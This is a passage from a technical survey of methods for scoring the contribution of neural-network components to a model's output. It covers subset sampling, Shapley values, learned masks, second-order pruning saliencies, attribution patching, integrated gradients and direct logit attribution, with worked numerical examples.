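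If they do interact, the cancellation is incomplete. Suppose that overwriting $n$ and $n'$ together has an effect of $\sigma_{nn'}$ beyond the sum of their separate effects, and that there are no interactions among three or more components. In the runs that overwrote $n$, each $n'$ is also overwritten with probability $p$ and brings this extra effect with it. Kramár and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{I}(n)] = I(n) + p \sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{nn'}$$

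A smaller $p$ reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier. With $p = 0.01$, only about 100 of 10,000 runs overwrite a given component.

Kramár and colleagues count the second term as bias because they want a low-compute estimate of the effect of replacing one component. The term belongs in the score if the goal is to measure a component's part in many combinations. When removals are independent, a linear regression like COAR's would also converge to the difference between the two means with unlimited runs, apart from the sign. The two papers therefore compute nearly the same number but use it to measure different things.

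Subset sampling works well for describing a behaviour across many prompts, because each run can use a new prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues also tried grouping components into blocks, overwriting each block as a whole, and then testing individual components in the blocks with the largest effects. A recursive version groups the blocks into larger blocks. Both methods must start again for every prompt pair, and a block can look unimportant if its components have opposite effects that cancel out. In their experiments, a derivative formula found the most important components with less compute than any of these sampling methods.

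### Shapley values

COAR and subset sampling both require the researcher to choose how much of the model to remove. Shapley values avoid this choice by averaging over every amount. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are components, and $v(S)$ is the output metric when only the components in the set $S$ are active. The value of component $i$ is

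$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ components. The bracket is the gain from adding component $i$ to a model that contains only $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$ when all the components line up in random order. One can therefore compute $\phi_i$ by starting with an empty model, switching components on in random order, recording the gain when $i$ comes on, and averaging over all orders. Sets of every size get the same total weight.

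The usual argument for Shapley values is that they are the only scores that satisfy certain axioms. *Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) cites three. Local accuracy requires the scores to sum to the difference between the full model's output and the empty model's. Missingness requires an absent component to score zero. Consistency requires that a component's score not fall if the model changes so that the component adds at least as much to every set of other components as before. The effects of replacing one component at a time violate local accuracy whenever components interact.

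Exact computation requires $v(S)$ for every possible set, or $2^n$ values. Held and Yang studied XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, for which this is about $2 \times 10^{43}$ evaluations. They had fine-tuned the model on English examples only, to judge whether one sentence implies another, and suspected that some heads were harming its performance in other languages. They measured $v(S)$ as accuracy on 512 examples, minus the accuracy with every head switched off, and made the computation feasible in three ways:

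- They sampled random orders instead of using all of them.
- They abandoned each order once fewer than half of the heads remained, partly to favour effects that occur when most of the network is present.
- They stopped sampling a head once they could be confident that it was not harmful. This is a technique from bandit problems, in which a gambler must decide which slot machines are worth further plays.

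For the third step they used a bound on the distance between a head's true mean gain $\mu$ and the mean $\hat\mu$ of $t$ samples,

$$|\hat\mu - \mu| \le s_t \sqrt{\frac{2 \log(3/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{3R \log(3/\delta)}{t}$$

where $s_t$ is the standard deviation of the samples, $R$ is their range and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. Held and Yang set $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, so the last term is about $10.2/t$ even when the samples barely vary. Confirming that a head adds half a percentage point of accuracy therefore takes more than 2,000 samples.

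By Held and Yang's count, computing these scores took about $3.27 \times 10^{16}$ floating-point operations, 98 times the $3.33 \times 10^{14}$ needed for a gradient-based score. The gradient score, from earlier work on pruning, used the magnitude of the derivative and so couldn't distinguish a harmful head from a helpful one. Shapley values are signed, and one head in layer 6 had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages.

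Removing the heads with reliably negative Shapley values, between four and nine per language, raised accuracy in all 15 languages, by 1.59 percentage points on average. When Held and Yang removed the same number of heads by gradient score, accuracy mostly stayed about the same. They also removed heads one after another down the whole of each ranking. Averaged over all stages, the model pruned by Shapley value was only 0.6 points more accurate than the one pruned by gradient score, but with 44% of the heads remaining it was 12.2 points more accurate. Once more than 80% of the heads were gone, the model pruned by gradient score did better, though neither model was much better than chance.

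On a second task, labelling parts of speech, removing 18 heads chosen by their scores raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3%, so about two-fifths of the gain did not depend on the scores.

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the same sampling scheme to BERT and the related model RoBERTa. For each of 67 English grammatical constructions, they scored each model's 144 heads by their contribution to accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. They grouped constructions with similar head scores, and many that linguists class together fell into the same group. As a check, they removed the ten highest-scoring heads for a construction, 7% of the total, and accuracy dropped substantially.

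In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) scored whole attention and MLP blocks in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that distant blocks interact weakly, so they removed only neighbouring blocks, at most four at a time. For the 64 blocks of Llama 3 8B, their formula gives about 250 combinations instead of $2^{64}$. The three highest-scoring blocks received 29.1% of the total score in Llama 3 8B, 37.0% in Llama 3 70B and 37.5% in Mixtral 8x7B. Nearly all of these top blocks were in the first two layers, and removing one of them often reduced the model to random guessing.

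These shortcuts weaken the argument from the axioms. An average that omits every set with fewer than half of the heads, or with more than four blocks missing, is not a Shapley value, and the resulting scores need not sum to the model's performance. Zhang and colleagues accept that truncation inflates their scores but maintain that the ordering remains accurate, arguing that the omitted gains are close to zero because a model missing many layers only guesses. But their cut-off is at four blocks, and their own results show that removing a single block usually does little harm, so many of the omitted combinations may still work. The percentages are best read as shares of the estimated scores, and the scores as averages over lightly damaged models.

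### Learning which components to keep

Random removal spends most of its runs on sets that are of no particular interest. Mask learning uses gradient descent to search for a good set. Each component gets a mask value $z_i$ between 0 and 1, which states how much of its own activation it keeps, with the rest coming from the replacement. Training adjusts the values to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

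Mask learning minimizes the task loss plus a sparsity penalty, which favors using few components. During training, the model runs with many components partly replaced at once, so the scores depend on the effects of replacing components in combination, as COAR's do. But each update uses derivatives, which makes mask learning a hybrid of the statistical and closed-form approaches.

The main difficulty is that a component is either in the set or out of it, and gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes two common solutions. One passes each score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, and makes the curve steeper during training until nearly every value is close to 0 or 1. The other adds random noise to the scores, stretches the results slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, and clips them back to it,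 so that many values are exactly 0 or 1.

Both solutions require the penalty to be tuned carefully, and training can be unstable. Each run also produces a mask of roughly one size, so a researcher who wants the best 5, 50 and 500 components has to train three times. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, training masks across a range of sizes took about 50 times as much computation as their own method.

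Their method, published in September 2026, has no sparsity penalty and covers every size in one training run. It gives each of the $N$ components a score $s_i$, starting at zero, and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a prompt pair and a random budget $k$ between 1 and $N-1$, which is the number of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into mask values $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Find the shift $c_k$ that makes the mask values sum to $k$ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.
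3. Run the model on the clean prompt. Replace each component's output with $\alpha_i$ times the output it computes from its current inputs, plus $1 - \alpha_i$ times its value on the contrasting prompt.
4. Compute the loss, for example the negative of the logit difference.
5. Pass the derivatives back through the model and the mask to the scores, and update the scores.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and with a budget of 2, they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every value but never changes their order. The sets selected with smaller budgets are therefore contained in those selected with larger budgets, and after training the researcher can read off the top $k$ components for any $k$.

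Nesting is a restriction because the best pair of components may not include the best single one. For example, two heads that work only together may be the best pair even though neither is useful alone. Arora and colleagues have some evidence that this rarely matters in practice. They trained masks of different sizes separately with the older methods, which don't require nesting, and the resulting sets were still nearly nested.

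Another possible weakness is that training blends two activations, while the finished ranking has to work when components are fully kept or fully replaced. Arora and colleagues tried training with all-or-nothing masks and approximate derivatives, but the blends worked better overall. Some all-or-nothing versions ranked components very poorly for indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The method takes a moderate amount of compute. Arora and colleagues used 500 training steps to score heads and MLP blocks, and 5,000 for neurons or for connections between components, with one backward pass per step. These steps produce one ranking for a whole task, whereas COAR used 200,000 runs to score the components for a single story. The method also ranked first on the leaderboard of MIB, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

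### What the first training step computes

Arora and colleagues prove that their method begins as a form of integrated gradients. All the scores start at zero, so at the first step every component has the same mask value, $t = k/N$. Let $g_i(t)$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to component $i$'s mask value at that point. Raising $s_i$ raises $\alpha_i$ at a rate of $t(1-t)$, which is the slope of the sigmoid. But the mask values must still sum to $k$, so the others fall slightly to compensate, and this subtracts the average derivative $\bar{g}(t)$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is therefore

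$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = t(1-t)\,\big[ g_i(t) - \bar{g}(t) \big]$$

The budget is random, so $t$ is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging over it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i}\right] \approx \frac{1}{6} \left( \text{IG}_i - \frac{1}{N} \sum_j \text{IG}_j \right), \qquad \text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 6t(1-t)\, g_i(t)\, dt$$

with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The integral averages derivatives along a path from the fully replaced model at $t = 0$ to the clean run at $t = 1$, which is what integrated gradients does. There are two differences from the standard version. The weight $6t(1-t)$ emphasises the middle of the path, and each score is relative to the average component. Plain gradient descent moves the score in the opposite direction to this derivative, so a component rises if restoring it lowers the loss by more than average.

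The distribution of budgets determines the weighting. Drawing $k$ evenly on a logarithmic scale makes small budgets more common and changes the weight to $2(1-t)$, which favours states where most of the model is replaced. A distribution that favours both very small and very large budgets removes the weighting.

The result applies only to the expected first step of plain gradient descent. Arora and colleagues mostly used Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant $\epsilon$. With the usual $\epsilon$, Adam's first step depends only on the sign of the derivative, so components with large and small effects get updates of the same size. Plain gradient descent and Adam performed about equally well for heads and MLP blocks. But for neurons and other small components, they had to raise $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$, which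 brings the first step closer to integrated gradients.

From the second step on, the method differs from integrated gradients in a more useful way. Components with higher scores now keep more of their clean activations, so each new derivative is taken with the model in a state close to the circuit given by the current scores. Integrated gradients never takes derivatives in such states because it moves all the components along the path together. With this method, a component that helps only when certain others are intact can gain score once their scores have risen.

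The final scores have no natural unit. Adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, because the shift $c_k$ absorbs it, and under plain gradient descent they always sum to zero. They therefore don't divide the output into shares the way Shapley values do, and they can't predict the size of a drop the way COAR's scores can.

Arora and colleagues see an advantage in this. They cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) about scores that sum to the total change in output and that, for a sum of functions, equal the sum of each function's scores. The theorem shows that such scores can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. Matryoshka Attribution's scores have neither property, so the theorem does not apply to them. They may still rank components poorly, so researchers have to test the ranking by measuring circuit faithfulness.

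## Computing scores from derivatives

Activation patching and random removal require a new model run for every change they test. Using derivatives avoids most of these runs. The derivative of the metric with respect to an activation or a weight is the rate at which the metric changes with that value. Multiplying this rate by the size of a change estimates the change's effect on the metric, so a few passes can score millions of components.

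### One expansion for weights and activations

Let $z$ be the list of numbers that a researcher might change, whether weights or activations, and let $\delta$ be the change. The Taylor expansion of the metric around the unchanged model is

$$F(z + \delta) - F(z) = g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the list of first derivatives, and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. A diagonal entry $h_{kk}$ measures how sharply the metric curves as $z_k$ changes. An off-diagonal entry measures how much changing one number alters the effect of changing another.

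The choice of metric determines which term matters most. Training pushes the average loss to a minimum, where the gradient with respect to the weights is close to zero, so the second-order term dominates. A logit difference on one prompt is not at a minimum, so its gradient is usually far from zero and the first-order term may be enough. Researchers who prune models (delete weights to make them smaller) have therefore mostly used second derivatives, while those who look for the components that produce a behaviour have mostly used first derivatives.

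### Second derivatives and the deletion of weights

Le Cun and colleagues made three simplifications in *Optimal Brain Damage* (OBD). They assumed that training had converged, which removes the gradient term. They ignored third and higher derivatives. They also ignored the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which had 6.5 million entries for a network of only 2,600 parameters. Deleting weight $w_k$ means a change of $-w_k$, so the predicted increase in the loss is

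$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\, h_{kk} w_k^2$$

A backward pass similar to the usual one computes all the diagonal entries. In a network that recognized handwritten digits, the sum of the deleted weights' saliencies matched the actual increase in error until about 800 of the 2,578 parameters were deleted. After that, the error rose faster than predicted because interactions between deleted weights mattered more and the later deletions removed larger weights. With retraining, the network performed almost as well as before with about 1,500 parameters deleted.

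*Optimal Brain Surgeon* (OBS), which Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced, keeps the full Hessian and lets the other weights readjust. Hassibi and Stork looked for the change $\delta$ that deletes $w_k$ with the smallest possible increase in the loss. The solution is

$$\delta = -\frac{w_k}{[H^{-1}]_{kk}}\, H^{-1} e_k, \qquad s_k = \frac{w_k^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{kk}}$$

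where $e_k$ is a vector with a one in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. When the Hessian is diagonal, this saliency equals OBD's.

Two weights are enough to show the difference. Let

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = (1, 1)$$

OBD gives the first weight a saliency of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1^2 = 1$. The inverse Hessian has $\tfrac{2}{3}$ on its diagonal, so OBS gives $1 / (2 \times \tfrac{2}{3}) = 0.75$. The OBS score is lower because OBS also raises the second weight from 1 to 1.5. This adds 0.25 to the loss through the second weight's own curvature but removes 0.5 through the interaction, because the larger second weight compensates for part of the first one's effect. Deleting both weights raises the loss by 3, which is more than the sum of the two weights' scores under either method.

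The two formulas therefore measure different kinds of contribution. Like replacement, OBD estimates the harm to the existing network when one weight is set to zero. OBS estimates the harm that would remain after the other weights were adjusted to compensate as well as possible. If two weights had exactly the same function, OBS would score both near zero, even though deleting either one without adjusting the other would harm the network. Those scores are appropriate for making a model smaller but misleading for finding which weights the present model uses.

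For pruning, the repair can matter a lot. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network on exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In their example, deleting either the smallest weight or the one with the lowest OBD saliency left a network that could not relearn the function with more training. OBS deleted a different weight and adjusted the rest, and the error stayed at zero. Every Hessian they examined had large off-diagonal entries.

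### Pruning language models with the same formulas

The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) avoids computing it by pruning each weight matrix separately. For a matrix $W$ with inputs $X$ from some sample text, the method tries to keep the output $WX$ as close as possible to its original value. *ROSE* (Su and Wang, 2026) describes the steps. The squared error in $WX$ is exactly quadratic in the weights, and its Hessian is $XX^\top$ up to a constant, so computing the Hessian requires no backward pass. SparseGPT works through the matrix from left to right in blocks of columns, deleting weights in each block and adjusting the columns that remain. It removed 50–60% of the weights of the 175-billion-parameter model OPT-175B in under 4.5 hours with little loss of accuracy.

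A simpler method, Wanda, scores each weight by $|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$, its magnitude times the norm of the input it multiplies, and leaves the other weights alone. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) describes Wanda as a first-order alternative to SparseGPT. But the $j$th diagonal entry of $XX^\top$ is $\lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$, so Wanda's score is the square root of the OBD saliency for the layer's output error and ranks weights in the same order. The main pruning scores differ mostly in which Hessian they use:

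| Method | Score, up to a constant and a square root | Hessian | Other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $w_k^2$ | the same curvature for every weight | unchanged |
| OBD | $h_{kk} w_k^2$ | diagonal, for the training loss | unchanged |
| OBS | $w_k^2 / [H^{-1}]_{kk}$ | full, for the training loss | adjusted |
| Wanda | $W_{ij}^2 \lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$ | diagonal, for one layer's output | unchanged |
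| SparseGPT | $W_{ij}^2 / [(XX^\top)^{-1}]_{jj}$ | full, for one layer's output | adjusted |

The two layer-wise scores take little compute, but they measure a weight's contribution to its own layer's output, and much of that output may have little effect on later layers. They also fail when more weights are removed. Su and Wang report that pruning Llama 3 8B with SparseGPT raised its perplexity from 6.14 to 15.23 when 60% of the weights were removed, and to 203.45 at 80%. With Wanda, perplexity rose to 23.34 and 986.97. Processing the columns with the largest expected errors first, while many weights remain to compensate, lowered the SparseGPT perplexity at 80% only to 172.14.

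Two papers from late 2026 again compute scores from the loss of the whole model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes weights gradually while continuing to train the model, and scores each weight by $\tfrac{1}{2} \hat{v}_k w_k^2$. This is the OBD formula with the curvature replaced by $\hat{v}_k$, a running average of squared gradients, which approximates the curvature near a minimum under certain assumptions. The Adam optimiser already stores this average, so the score requires no extra passes. On LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity rose from 5.47 before pruning to 13.48 with 95% of the weights removed and 19.67 with 99% removed. SparseGPT followed by the same amount of training reached 18.75 and 35.53.

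The saliency formula explains only part of this gain. When Jang and colleagues used the same formula to delete 90% of the weights in one step and then retrained, perplexity was 14.11, worse than the 13.18 they got by deleting the smallest weights and retraining. Removing the weights gradually lowered it to 11.60. The formula did help within the gradual procedure. With 90% of OPT-125M's weights removed, it gave a perplexity of 43.84, compared with 47.62 for the better of two magnitude rankings. Despite their low perplexity, the pruned models did much worse on maths problems and open-ended questions.

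*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that looks like a first-order one, $|w_k|$ times the average absolute gradient. In practice it is close to Jang and colleagues' score, because ranking by $\hat{v}_k w_k^2$ is the same as ranking by $|w_k| \sqrt{\hat{v}_k}$. Both scores then multiply a weight by the typical size of its gradient and ignore the gradient's sign. Jang and colleagues also tested a score that keeps the sign, using a running average of signed gradients. It did worse, with a perplexity of 54.30 on OPT-125M with 90% of weights removed, probably because gradients from different batches cancel out near a minimum. With 95% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights removed, Randrianantenaina and colleagues' perplexity was 28.56, but they trained on about an eighth as much text and updated only a small share of the weights, so the comparison with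 13.48 is weak evidence about which score is better.

The same formulas extend to groups of weights. *S$^3$* (2026) adds up the OBD saliencies over a block, and its version of OBS uses the block's part of the inverse Hessian. For a block containing both weights of the earlier example, OBD gives 2 and OBS gives 3, which is the true increase in loss. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) applies OBS to a matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of the directions that make up the matrix.

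### Attribution patching

To score activations, a researcher can keep only the first-order term. Attribution patching estimates the effect $I(n)$ of replacing component $n$ as

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{contrast}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial n}\right|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

which is the change in the component's activation multiplied by the gradient on the clean prompt. Kramár and colleagues credit the method's use in language models to Neel Nanda in 2022. It has four steps:

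1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, save every activation and compute the metric.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric to get its derivative with respect to every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the clean activation from the contrasting one, multiply each entry by its derivative and add up the products.

Suppose a head's output changes by $(-1, 0.5)$ between the prompts and the gradient is $(3, 1)$. The score is $-3 + 0.5 = -2.5$, which predicts that replacing the head would lower the logit difference by 2.5.

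One backward pass is enough because the metric is a single number and all the components share the residual stream. For a logit difference, the gradient at the top of the stream is the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two answers, apart from the final normalisation. At each block on the way down, the backward pass keeps the gradient from above and adds the stream's influence on the metric through that block. The total work therefore does not depend on how many components the researcher wants to score.

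All the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same stream, so they share the same gradient vector. Each head's score is the dot product of that vector with the change in the head's output. A neuron's derivative is the dot product of its fixed output vector with the gradient of the stream. Once the gradient is computed, scoring another component takes only a multiplication and a sum. The gradient includes every route through later layers, so attribution patching estimates a component's total effect. To estimate only the direct effect, a researcher can use the gradient from the top of the stream for every layer.

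Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompts, so a component can get a high score even if its measured effects on different prompts cancel out. They use the estimates mainly to decide which components to test first, then check the highest-scoring ones by patching them. These checks are necessary because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, while patching can change an activation enough to move an attention softmax far from where it started.

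### Gradient times value

Attribution patching belongs to an older family of scores that multiply a quantity by its gradient. If the replacement value is zero, the change in activation is $-n$, and the estimate becomes $-n^\top \partial F / \partial n$. For a weight, the corresponding score is $-w_k g_k$, known as gradient times parameter. Le Cun and colleagues dropped this first-order term, but it can still be useful for a metric that is not at a minimum, such as the logit difference on one task.

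The scores for weights and activations are closely related. Suppose a neuron's input is $a = \sum_j w_j x_j$. The derivative with respect to $w_j$ is $x_j\, \partial F/\partial a$, so

$$\sum_j w_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_j} = a\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

Summing gradient times parameter over the neuron's input weights therefore gives gradient times activation for the neuron's input. With several token positions, both quantities are sums over positions.

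Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used another version of this score to prune attention heads. They imagined a gate $\xi_h$ that multiplies the output of head $h$ and equals 1 in the normal model. A head's importance was the average size of the derivative of the loss with respect to its gate:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \text{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

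where $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output. By the chain rule, this equals the absolute attribution patching score with zero as the replacement. It therefore has the drawbacks of zero ablation and of unsigned scores, which attribution patching avoids if the researcher uses a contrasting prompt and keeps the sign.

### Scoring a connection

Two heads can both matter to a behaviour without exchanging any information, so researchers often want to score the connection between them. In edge attribution patching, the score of the connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$ is

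$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = \big(a_u(x_{\text{contrast}}) - a_u(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}\right|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$ and $\text{in}_v$ is the input to $v$. The input to $v$ is a sum that contains $a_u$ as one of its terms. If only $v$ receives the altered output, its input shifts by exactly the change in $a_u$, and the derivative converts this shift into a change in the metric. This is the first-order counterpart of using path patching to send an altered output to one later component.

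The scores of all the connections that leave $u$, including its direct connection to the logits, add up to the attribution patching score of $u$. A head that scores 3 through one later head and −2 through another therefore has a total score of only 1, and a researcher who looked only at component scores might discard it.

Scoring connections takes more dot products than scoring components, but no more forward or backward passes. Measuring the connections directly takes a separate forward pass for each connection on each pair of prompts. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 79,000 connections in the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, treating each attention head's query, key, value and output as separate components.

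### Averaging the gradient along a path

The gradient on the clean prompt can poorly predict the effect of a large change. Let the metric be $F = \min(a, 1)$, with $a = 2$ on the clean prompt and $a = 0$ on the contrasting one. The metric is flat at $a = 2$, so attribution patching gives a score of zero, but changing $a$ to 0 lowers the metric from 1 to 0. Path methods instead average the gradient as $a$ moves from 0 to 2, which gives 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. These methods usually subtract the contrasting value from the clean one, so a positive score marks a component that raises the metric.

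Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this idea for inputs under the name integrated gradients. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

Its best-known property is completeness, which means the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. This holds because, by the chain rule, the metric changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, \partial F / \partial x_i$ as $t$ increases, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change.

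Completeness does not determine how the total is divided. In the earlier toy case, $F = a \times b$, with clean values of 2 and 3 and contrasting values of zero. Moving both components together along a straight line gives each a score of 3. If $a$ moves first, it scores 0 because $b$ is still zero, and $b$ then scores all 6. Moving $b$ first reverses the scores. Here the straight-line scores equal the average over the two orders, which is the Shapley value, but in general straight-line scores and Shapley values can differ.

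Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to internal parts. They called the score conductance. For a neuron with activation $y$ it is

$$\text{Cond}(y) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\, \frac{dy}{dt}\, dt$$

where the input still moves from baseline to clean and $dy/dt$ is how fast the neuron's activation changes on the way. Conductance adds up to the full change in the metric over any set of neurons that all information must pass through. In a transformer, such a set has to include the residual stream, because the stream carries information past every head and MLP. Adding up the conductance of every head in every layer would count many effects more than once.

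### Two paths for language models

The path average has two versions for connections in a language model, both called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). Both multiply the same change in $a_u$ by the gradient at $\text{in}_v$, averaged over a few steps ($Z = 5$ in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark). They differ in which values change during those steps.

In the inputs version, the researcher blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and lets the model compute everything else:

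$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \big(a_u(x_{\text{clean}}) - a_u(x_{\text{contrast}})\big)^\top\, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{z=1}^{Z} \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}\right|_{e' + \frac{z}{Z}(e - e')}$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the clean and contrasting embeddings. In the activations version, the prompt stays clean, and the researcher overwrites the activation itself with blends of its two values.

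The choice of path can change the score even in the toy case. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are in different layers and that $b$ does not depend on $a$. If blending the embeddings moves both steadily from zero to their clean values, the inputs version with many small steps gives each a score of 3. In the activations version, $b$ stays at its clean value of 3 while $a$ moves, so $a$ scores 6, and $b$ also scores 6 when it moves alone. These scores match the measured effects of replacing each component. If only one component moves and the steps are small enough, the activations version recovers that component's replacement effect exactly. In practice, researchers move a whole layer together to save compute, so the joint effect is split among the components in that layer.

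The inputs version resembles conductance, but conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step, while the inputs version multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. Suppose an activation follows $y = t^2$ and the metric is $y^2$. Conductance gives $\int_0^1 2t^2 \times 2t\, dt = 1$, the full change in the metric. The inputs version gives $\int_0^1 2t^2\, dt = \tfrac{2}{3}$. Its scores may therefore not add up to the full change in the metric, even over a set of components that all information passes through.

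Both versions pass through states that no real prompt produces. For example, no token has an embedding halfway between those of "Mary" and "Alice". In the inputs version, the model at least computes all later activations from the same blended input, whereas in the activations version it combines blended activations in one layer with clean ones elsewhere.

The inputs version also takes less compute. With $Z$ steps, it needs about $Z$ forward and backward passes per prompt pair, while the activations version needs about $Z$ of each per layer. For a 32-layer model such as Llama 3.1 8B, five steps take 5 passes of each kind with the inputs version and 160 with the activations version. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used the inputs version to score between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons per model, on 1,000 examples from each of six tasks.

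## Dividing the output into shares

The fourth account defines a component's contribution as its share of the output that the model actually produced, and the shares must sum to the whole output. If the logit difference is 3 and a head's share is 1.2, the head accounts for 40% of it. The other three accounts, replacement, random removal and derivatives, instead compare the model's actual run with another run, measured or estimated, in which components take different values.

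To divide the output into shares, researchers run the model only on a real prompt, so they don't need a contrasting prompt, which some behaviours lack, and they never put the model into an unnatural state. But a transformer multiplies and rescales vectors as well as adding them, and only a sum has obvious shares, so researchers have to choose rules for dividing everything else.

### Direct logit attribution

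The simplest method divides only the final sum. After the last layer, many recent models divide the residual stream $h_L$ by its root mean square $s$, multiply each entry by a learned weight, and apply the unembedding. Let $d$ be the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John", with the learned weights already multiplied in. The logit difference is then

$$F = \frac{d^\top h_L}{s} = \sum_c \frac{d^\top c}{s}$$

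where $c$ runs over the token embedding and the output of every head and MLP at the final position. Each term is one component's share, provided that one holds $s$ at its value in this run.

Suppose that the stream has only two entries, that $d = (2, 1)$, and that three components write to the stream. Their outputs add up to $(7, 1)$, whose root mean square is 5.

| Component | Output | Share of the logit difference |
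|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (−1, 3) | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Early head | (1, −2) | 0/5 = 0 |
| Late MLP | (7, 0) | 14/5 = 2.8 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 15/5 = 3.0 |

These shares don't predict the effect of removing a component. Without the MLP, the stream would be $(0, 1)$. The normalisation would scale up this shorter vector, so the logit difference would fall by 1.59 instead of 2.8. In a real model with hundreds of components, removing one usually changes the scale much less.

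The more serious problem is that direct shares leave out indirect effects. Suppose the MLP writes $(7, 0)$ only because it reads the early head's output, and would otherwise write nothing. Removing the head would then lower the logit difference from 3 to 0.45, yet the head's share is zero. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out that direct logit attribution therefore reveals little about early layers.

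### Late and early layers in reward models

In April 2026, *reward-lens* compared direct attribution with activation patching on two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. A reward model outputs a single number, roughly the dot product of its final residual stream with a fixed vector, so that vector takes the place of $d$. For each model and each of three qualities of an answer, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers.

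The patching experiment overwrote each of the 64 attention and MLP blocks, one at a time, with its activations on the worse answer. The rank correlations between the sizes of the shares and the sizes of the patching effects were mostly negative:

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

The contrast was clearest for helpfulness in Skywork. The last three MLPs had the largest shares, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward, but almost no patching effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the first attention block, at 6.09. For correctness, attention blocks in the middle layers had the largest effects.

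*reward-lens* explains the gap by redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate when a late MLP changes. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the output vector come after it. A likelier explanation is that this MLP adds about the same amount to the reward of both answers. That amount counts towards the MLP's share, but swapping the MLP's output on one answer for its output on the other barely changes the reward.

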